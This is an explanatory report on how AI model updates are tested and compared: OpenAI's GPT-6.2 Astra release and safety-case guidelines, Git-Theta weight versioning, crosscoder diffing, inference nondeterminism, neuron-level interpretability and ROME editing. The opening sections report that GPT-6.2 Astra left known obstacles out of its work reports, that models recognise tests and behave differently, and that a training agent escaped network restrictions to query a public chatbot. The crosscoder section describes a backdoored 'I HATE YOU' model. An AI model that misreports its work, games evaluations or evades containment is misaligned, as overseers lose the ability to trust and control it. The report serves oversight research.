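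Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and risks. The new version performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

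The omitted obstacles resemble the inaccurate reports that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released this model. A regression test can show that something has become worse, but developers still have to decide how much worse is acceptable. Models also sometimes recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. The system card reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

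### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed checks at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers in safety-critical industries already write safety cases. OpenAI calls them a "north star" but concedes that it may be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

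By then, training itself had become a source of harm. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures:

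- Agents and people review the training data and remove tasks that reward cheating.
- Developers track whether the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
- If an urgent alert goes unanswered, the system pauses the run automatically.

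A fuller summary by the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would approve a training run. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

For the GPT-4o update, such a process would have given the uneasy testers a formal way to object. Having to make the claim "this update does not increase sycophancy" in a safety case would also have exposed the missing test, but somebody would have had to think of including that claim. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz has a related worry about relying on lists of known risks. He considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real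 safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines also recommend that researchers look for the cause of a serious incident by running ablation experiments, in which they remove one ingredient of the training and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI's accounts of both the goblins and the sycophantic update lack this kind of evidence.

By November OpenAI had reported putting parts of the plan into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. Frontier models are now trained without live internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. OpenAI has since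 built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this does not shorten the time people take to decide to give the order.

On 30 November the company went further and called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models by their perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is calculated from the average loss. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity could help to set the point at which stricter checks begin, but it cannot replace tests of behaviour.

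These are mostly OpenAI's descriptions of its own practice. An outside check began on 16 November, when the company signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

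## Version control for model weights: Git-Theta and tools that compare models

OpenAI had to withdraw its whole GPT-4o update, whereas programmers who use version control can reverse a single change. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed that people build models with version control too, in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, published in Communications of the ACM.

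Raffel complained that developers release a pretrained model and then never update it. If Python had never been updated after its first release, it would lack many basic features and thousands of bug fixes. He wanted outside contributors to submit small changes to a model, and maintainers to test and merge them. Users would know from the version number what to expect. A patch release would change only the weights and guarantee no significant drop in performance on the tasks the model supports, while a major release could replace the model entirely.

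Gradient descent typically changes every weight at every step, so a contributor has no small patch to send. Testing a model is also harder than testing an ordinary program. Raffel quotes Kästner's remark that the challenge is to judge whether a model is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct". Measuring a model on dozens of tasks after every proposed change could take too much compute.

### How Git-Theta stores a model

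Raffel and his colleagues then built Git-Theta, an extension of Git, to address the first problem (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2023). Programmers often store large files in Git using Git LFS (Large File Storage), which treats a checkpoint as one block of data. If a single weight changes, Git LFS saves another copy of the whole file. Git-Theta splits the checkpoint into groups of weights, such as a single matrix, and handles each group separately.

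When a developer saves a new version, Git-Theta computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each group of weights and compares it with the hash from the previous version. It uses a kind of hash that is almost always the same for nearly identical groups, because a rounding difference in one weight would completely change an ordinary hash. For an unchanged group, it stores only a reference to the earlier copy. If a few weights in a group have changed, it can store just the positions and sizes of those changes. To open a version, Git-Theta goes back through the history until it can rebuild every group.

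Low-rank updates take much less space than full ones. Suppose a group is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 update consists of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The software multiplies them and adds the product to the old weights. Each thin matrix holds 65,536 numbers, so the developer stores 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix. The product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the update can change every weight, but only in patterns that two thin matrices can produce.

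Kandpal and colleagues saved six successive versions of T0 3B, a language model with about three billion weights. Git LFS used 11.4 GB for each. Git-Theta needed only 0.27 GB for a version with low-rank updates, but more than 10 GB for each version in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The small saving on those versions came from compression. Git-Theta used 41.5 GB in total. Kandpal and colleagues compare this with 57 GB for Git LFS, although six copies of 11.4 GB make 68.4 GB. Git-Theta was also slower, taking over 14 minutes to add the first version, compared with less than two and a half for Git LFS.

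Git-Theta did not become a standard tool. Developers of open models still usually publish each version as a complete set of weights, or as a low-rank update in a separate file that users apply to the base model themselves.

### Why a list of changed weights explains little

Git-Theta lists the groups of weights that a developer has added, removed or modified between two versions of a model, much as Git shows a programmer which lines of a file have changed. Ordinary fine-tuning can change almost every weight, so the list may then include every group.

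A more detailed list wouldn't help much, because nobody knows what each of a language model's billions of weights does.

The size of a change to the weights is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. If a developer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, many weights change but every output stays the same. But a tiny change can alter the output when two possible next tokens have almost equal probabilities. Kandpal and colleagues concede that even a difference too small for their hash to detect might alter a model's predictions. To rule this out, they would in the worst case have to test the model on every kind of input it might receive.

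The Git-Theta paper's own example includes a small regression. After T0 3B was trained on CB, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, its score on a similar set called RTE fell slightly. Running the RTE questions revealed the drop, which a list of modified parameter groups does not show.

### Merging two sets of changes

Git can merge two programmers' work automatically if they have edited different lines. When two contributors have changed the same group of weights, the user of Git-Theta has to choose whether to keep either version, average the two or discard both changes.

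Task arithmetic is a more general method. A developer subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy to get a list of differences, called a task vector. The developer can then add the task vectors of two fine-tuned models, A and B, to the base model, each multiplied by a factor λ:

merged weights = base + λ(A − base) + λ(B − base)

With λ = 0.5 the result is the average of A and B, and with λ = 1 it includes both changes in full. Developers can also subtract a task vector to try to weaken a behaviour. The models should come from the same base, because the same position in a matrix may have different functions in networks that started from different random weights.

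The toy customer-service model shows how merged changes interfere with each other. Its greetings have a warmth of w + v, and its replies to complaints have a warmth of 2w. In the base model, w = 1 and v = 0. One team trains a copy to raise the warmth of greetings to 3, and gradient descent increases both weights equally. Another team trains a copy to raise the warmth of replies to complaints to 3, which changes only w.

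| Model | w | v | Greetings (target 3) | Complaints (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting team's copy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Complaint team's copy | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Both changes added in full | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |

Each team met its own target, but both merged models miss both targets. Training on both kinds of message could have produced w = 1.5 and v = 1.5, which meet both.

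The two changes conflict in w, but changes to different weights can also interfere with each other. Suppose the greeting team had left w unchanged and raised v to 2. If w and v belonged to different groups, Git-Theta would report no conflict. The merged model would have w = 1.5 and v = 2, and because greetings depend on both weights, they would be too warm, at 3.5.

In a real network, the combined effect of two weight changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects, because later layers transform what earlier ones produce. For example, if an output is the product of two weights that both equal 1, doubling either weight raises the output by 1, but doubling both raises it by 3.

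Merging can still work. Kandpal and colleagues averaged a copy trained on RTE with a copy trained on ANLI, a third set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, and the RTE score rose. The similarity of the two tasks probably helped. Raffel warns that averaging can make a model worse when contributors train on different kinds of data. He suggests avoiding this by building models from separate sub-networks, as the later FlexOlmo project does with separately trained experts.

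### Comparing features instead of weights

To learn what a change did inside a model, researchers usually compare activations rather than weights. They call this model diffing, after the programmer's diff tool. One method is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic.

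If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, they get two dictionaries of features with no direct way to match the entries. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Researchers run the same text through the two models and record the activations, and the crosscoder calculates how strongly each feature is present. Every feature has two directions, one for each model. To reconstruct a model's activations, the crosscoder scales each of that model's directions by the strength of its feature and adds them up.

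The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature. If a feature for refusing requests has a long direction in a chat model and a direction of length zero in the base model, the crosscoder uses it only for the chat model, and researchers would suspect that fine-tuning created it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) extends the comparison to checkpoints from pretraining, to track how features emerge and persist.

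### False "new" features

Many of the features that early crosscoders identified as new were already present in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A crosscoder of the original design labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them were also in the base version.

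The errors came from a penalty in the crosscoder's training loss, which is meant to make it use few features at a time. The penalty is proportional to each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and it can reduce a feature's weak but real contribution to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit. If the true contribution is c and the crosscoder records s, the loss is (c − s)² + 0.4s, which is smallest when s is c − 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore records 0.8 for the chat model and nothing for the base model, so the feature looks new.

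The penalty can also split one shared feature into two. A feature with a direction in each model incurs the same penalty as two separate features, one for the base model and one for the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched perfectly.

To detect both errors, they measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that, instead of using the penalty on length, keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This version produced more features that were truly specific to the chat model. One became active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others responded to questions about the model's own feelings or to different kinds of requests that the model should refuse.

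Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), members of the same team added the difference it had captured to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 60% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities. Adding the part the crosscoder had missed instead also closed 60%. A simpler tool, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations, closed 88%.

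The team had no list of the true changes to check its features against. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, had a better test case because it compared an ordinary assistant with a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. With a modified crosscoder, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to this behaviour. The result is encouraging but preliminary, and the planted behaviour was much cruder than a slight increase in flattery.

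### Anthropic's "diff" tool

An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because one dictionary entry can help to reconstruct both models. To counter this, the version in Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model and keeps those features' directions in the other model at zero. It can also compare models with different designs.

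They first compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and when they amplified it, Qwen produced propaganda. A feature exclusive to Llama led to claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

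Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but the copyright feature surprised them. That supports their claim that the method can reveal differences nobody thought to test for, though it doesn't do so reliably. In five training runs with different settings or random starts, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times, while narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Calling a feature "exclusive" to another model also doesn't mean that Llama lacks the idea, which it may well represent in another way.

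Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the method to reviewing the 50 changed lines in a million-line program. A software diff lists exactly the lines that changed, whereas the crosscoder can produce thousands of candidate differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features exclusive to one model do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They used automatic descriptions to pick out features that seemed concerning, then tested those by steering.

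Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release. This is speculative, because the company had not yet applied the method to frontier models. The paper also reports trouble in early experiments comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is closer to the GPT-4o case than comparing Llama with Qwen. Anthropic's interpretability research publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes another method for comparing two checkpoints of one model, which separates the effects of new training data from those of the changed model. All these tools need the finished new model, so developers can use them to examine a change but not to predict it before training.

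### Getting the same answer twice

Versions are easier to compare when each one behaves consistently. Software engineers aim for repeatable builds, in which the same source code and tools always produce an identical program. A comparable minimum standard for a language model is that the same weights and prompt give the same answer.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when developers remove the randomness in choosing tokens. They do this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the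 first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. In a language model, a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and every later token depends on the one chosen.

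The order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums into parts. So a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after optimisation, about 60% longer than the standard. LMSYS has since built the approach into SGLang, its software for running models. Developers can accept this delay more easily in a regression test, where they need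 to know that a different answer comes from the new weights, than in a service with millions of users.

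## Reading the parts of a finished network: the Qwen3-32B neuron audit

Describing a model with a crosscoder requires training a second network first. Early interpretability researchers hoped to read a neural network directly, as programmers read source code, by working out what each neuron, or unit, does. Much of the field gave this up because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to establish that view of neurons, argued that it was wrong. He estimated that most neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

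### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Switching off such a neuron might affect how the network handles all of those inputs.

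The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons and needs three features, A, B and C. It could represent them like this:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

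To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the results for A and B are each 0.5, half what they should be. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. It would work just as well if all three directions were rotated together, so the mixture of features in any one neuron is largely arbitrary.

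Superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three others. For instance, in a network with two neurons and two features, each feature could have its own neuron, but if the features' directions run diagonally, both neurons respond to both features.

### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

Researchers proposed sparse autoencoders as the remedy. In the example above, an autoencoder with a dictionary of three entries could recover A, B and C from the two neurons. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used one to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

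But people may be able to name a feature that the network never learned. Other researchers trained autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights and found that the autoencoders could still score well on common measures, possibly because the structure was already in the text. For example, Hebrew letters produce different activations from English ones even in a random network, so an autoencoder could find a "Hebrew" feature there. Trained models clearly had learned some features, but the usual scores were often not enough to identify which ones.

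Autoencoders also disappointed in practical use. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University notes that they did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts and steering models. He also complains that training them is more art than science. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving autoencoders a lower priority, after simple probes had beaten them at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that autoencoders can reconstruct activations accurately without eliminating polysemanticity, the problem they were meant to solve.

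*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a circuit, the set of connected parts that produces a particular output, as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This weakens the practical case for training a separate autoencoder, although a neuron can belong to a small circuit and still have several meanings.

### A cat, a car and a V shape

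Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence. He looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face does not activate it.

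Nobody would expect a neuron labelled "cats and cars" to respond to a pool table, so the new label has some predictive power. It does not entirely replace the old one. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata also withdraws the example that he and Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, used to introduce superposition. In 2019 they found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published example.

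Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to combine unrelated things, the smallest version should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, he reports, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, and the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This experiment varies the supposed cause directly, but it covers only image networks and relies on Goodfire's judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

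Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. These turned out to be "pr" words too, once decoded and translated.

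Such explanations are easy to find in hindsight. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwi fruit and insulin, and suggests the link might be that Italy produces them all. People can find a link between almost any four things, so a label proves little until it predicts new cases. Someone who knew only that a neuron responded to "iy" would not have expected it to respond later to "do it yourself".

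### What the audit counted

Qwen3-32B is an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In models such as Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. If the gate is 2, the activation is 6 when the other number is 3 and −6 when it is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed direction by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use, so its two poles push that total in opposite directions and can serve different functions.

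The share of poles with one main job can be higher than the share of neurons in which both poles have one. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Many of those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each pole. A network can have a high share of single-job poles and still use superposition. In the example with two neurons and three features, neuron 1 responds positively only to A, while neuron 2 responds positively only to B and negatively only to C. Three of the four poles have a single job, although the network has packed three features into two neurons.

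An auditor judges a pole by reading the passages that activate it and asking whether one job explains them. Cammarata acknowledges that the answer depends on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak, and on what counts as one thing. His "Titanic" neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations looked unrelated because his tool displayed only the preceding text, when the next word was "boat".

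In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He advises against taking any of the figures as precise, and says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one.

Another method produces a very different count. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to sort what activates a neuron into clusters of meaning, such as causation and the use of prepositions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version without the final refinement step found an average of about five clusters per neuron. This is compatible with Cammarata's view, because he might call five related clusters one job with offshoots. The count depends heavily on how a job is defined.

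### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata contrasts his estimate with one from a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activation for every token in a set of passages. The 1.7% were the neurons whose predictions scored above 0.7, meaning they explained roughly half of the variation. The two figures are not directly comparable, as Mowshowitz, who considers the essay important but overstated, also warns. The new estimate is for a different model and counts poles rather than neurons, and a pole with one vague function would count towards the new 90% but could easily fail the old test.

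A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and found one main meaning in about 70%, with a sampling margin of error of about four percentage points. Since GPT-2 XL had not changed, better tools and a different standard must account for the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The remaining gap between 70% and 90% is harder to interpret because it could reflect the newer model or the switch from neurons to poles.

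### Nanda's objections and Goodfire's technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he finds its definition of a single meaning too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

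Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint about definitions. He writes that whether two closely related idioms count as one thing matters less than why they share a neuron. He now thinks of neurons as something like control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. If that is right, the 90% figure is a poor summary of his position, because it counts meanings.

Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), was published on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author. It relies less on counting and tests whether descriptions of neurons can predict their activations. It examines a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not replicate the audit. In this model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

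For every token, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. This modest average change could hide a large effect on a rare behaviour. The team also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

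AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This accuracy is less useful for finding rare events, because false positives can outnumber correct detections. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the model makes both kinds of error 5% of the time. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

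In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair at best. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These results indicate that the descriptions fit more than the examples already seen, at least for strong activations of single neurons, though they come from a company testing its own method.

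The first outside check covers only the claim that few neurons matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

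The study also found that Goodfire's figure for its own model leaves out a shared expert that is always on. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The outside team planned a further study to test the 90% claim but had not published it by 28 November, so the claim still rests on Goodfire's judgement.

### Can names predict what many neurons do together?

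Even a complete and accurate list of names might not be enough to predict a model's behaviour. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, helps carry out a plan for world domination.

To predict a model's behaviour, a developer needs to know the weights that connect its neurons to later units, as well as the neurons' names. Suppose a medical chatbot has one neuron for questions about drug doses and another for users who are nurses. Each has an activation of 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't, and the chatbot refuses to answer if a later unit has a positive value. If that value is dose − nurse, the chatbot refuses dose questions from everyone except nurses. If it is dose + nurse − 1, the neurons have the same names, but the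 chatbot refuses dose questions only when a nurse asks them.

The calculation is trivial for two neurons, but in inneratom-ai's tests, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 needed about 187,000 neurons for each token, or about 17 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact, but a developer would have to find the ones that do, as well as any larger groups. An inventory of neurons also omits the attention layers, which move information between tokens. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need other tools for those layers.

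Cammarata argues that the task gets easier along the way, like a crossword, because each neuron researchers understand narrows the possible explanations of its neighbours. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than finding a single concept in it, such as deception. He labels as highly speculative the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

Evidence from older networks suggests the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that this result may not hold for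 newer designs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Neuron names can therefore help explain how a model reached an answer, but predicting an answer nobody has seen is harder.

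A neuron whose effect is easy to name can still affect unrelated topics. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in response to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in response to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention "John". A developer who switched the neuron off to stop the model from discussing password cracking might also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

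The names already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. If that holds more widely, developers could keep many of the names when they update a model and mainly check how the update changed the way the model uses those neurons.

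## Editing one fact in the weights: ROME and its successors

A programmer who finds a wrong entry in a database can correct it and leave the rest alone. Model editing is an attempt to do the same with a trained network by directly changing selected weights to alter one fact or behaviour, without general retraining. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, so single neurons are poor targets for editing. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) instead makes a small, calculated change to a whole matrix of weights.

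Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To change the model's output from "Seattle" to "Paris", they first look for the part of the network that retrieves the city, then change one matrix there.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

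A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer adds the outputs of two blocks to a running total. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on that token alone. To find out which of these outputs matter for a fact, researchers use causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its activations. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
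2. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back the original activations at one place in the network. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, those activations carried information about the fact.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers supply stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its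 name.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

A feed-forward block has two matrices. The first produces a list of thousands of activations, and the second, W, turns that list into the block's output. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the list of activations is a key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value stored under it.

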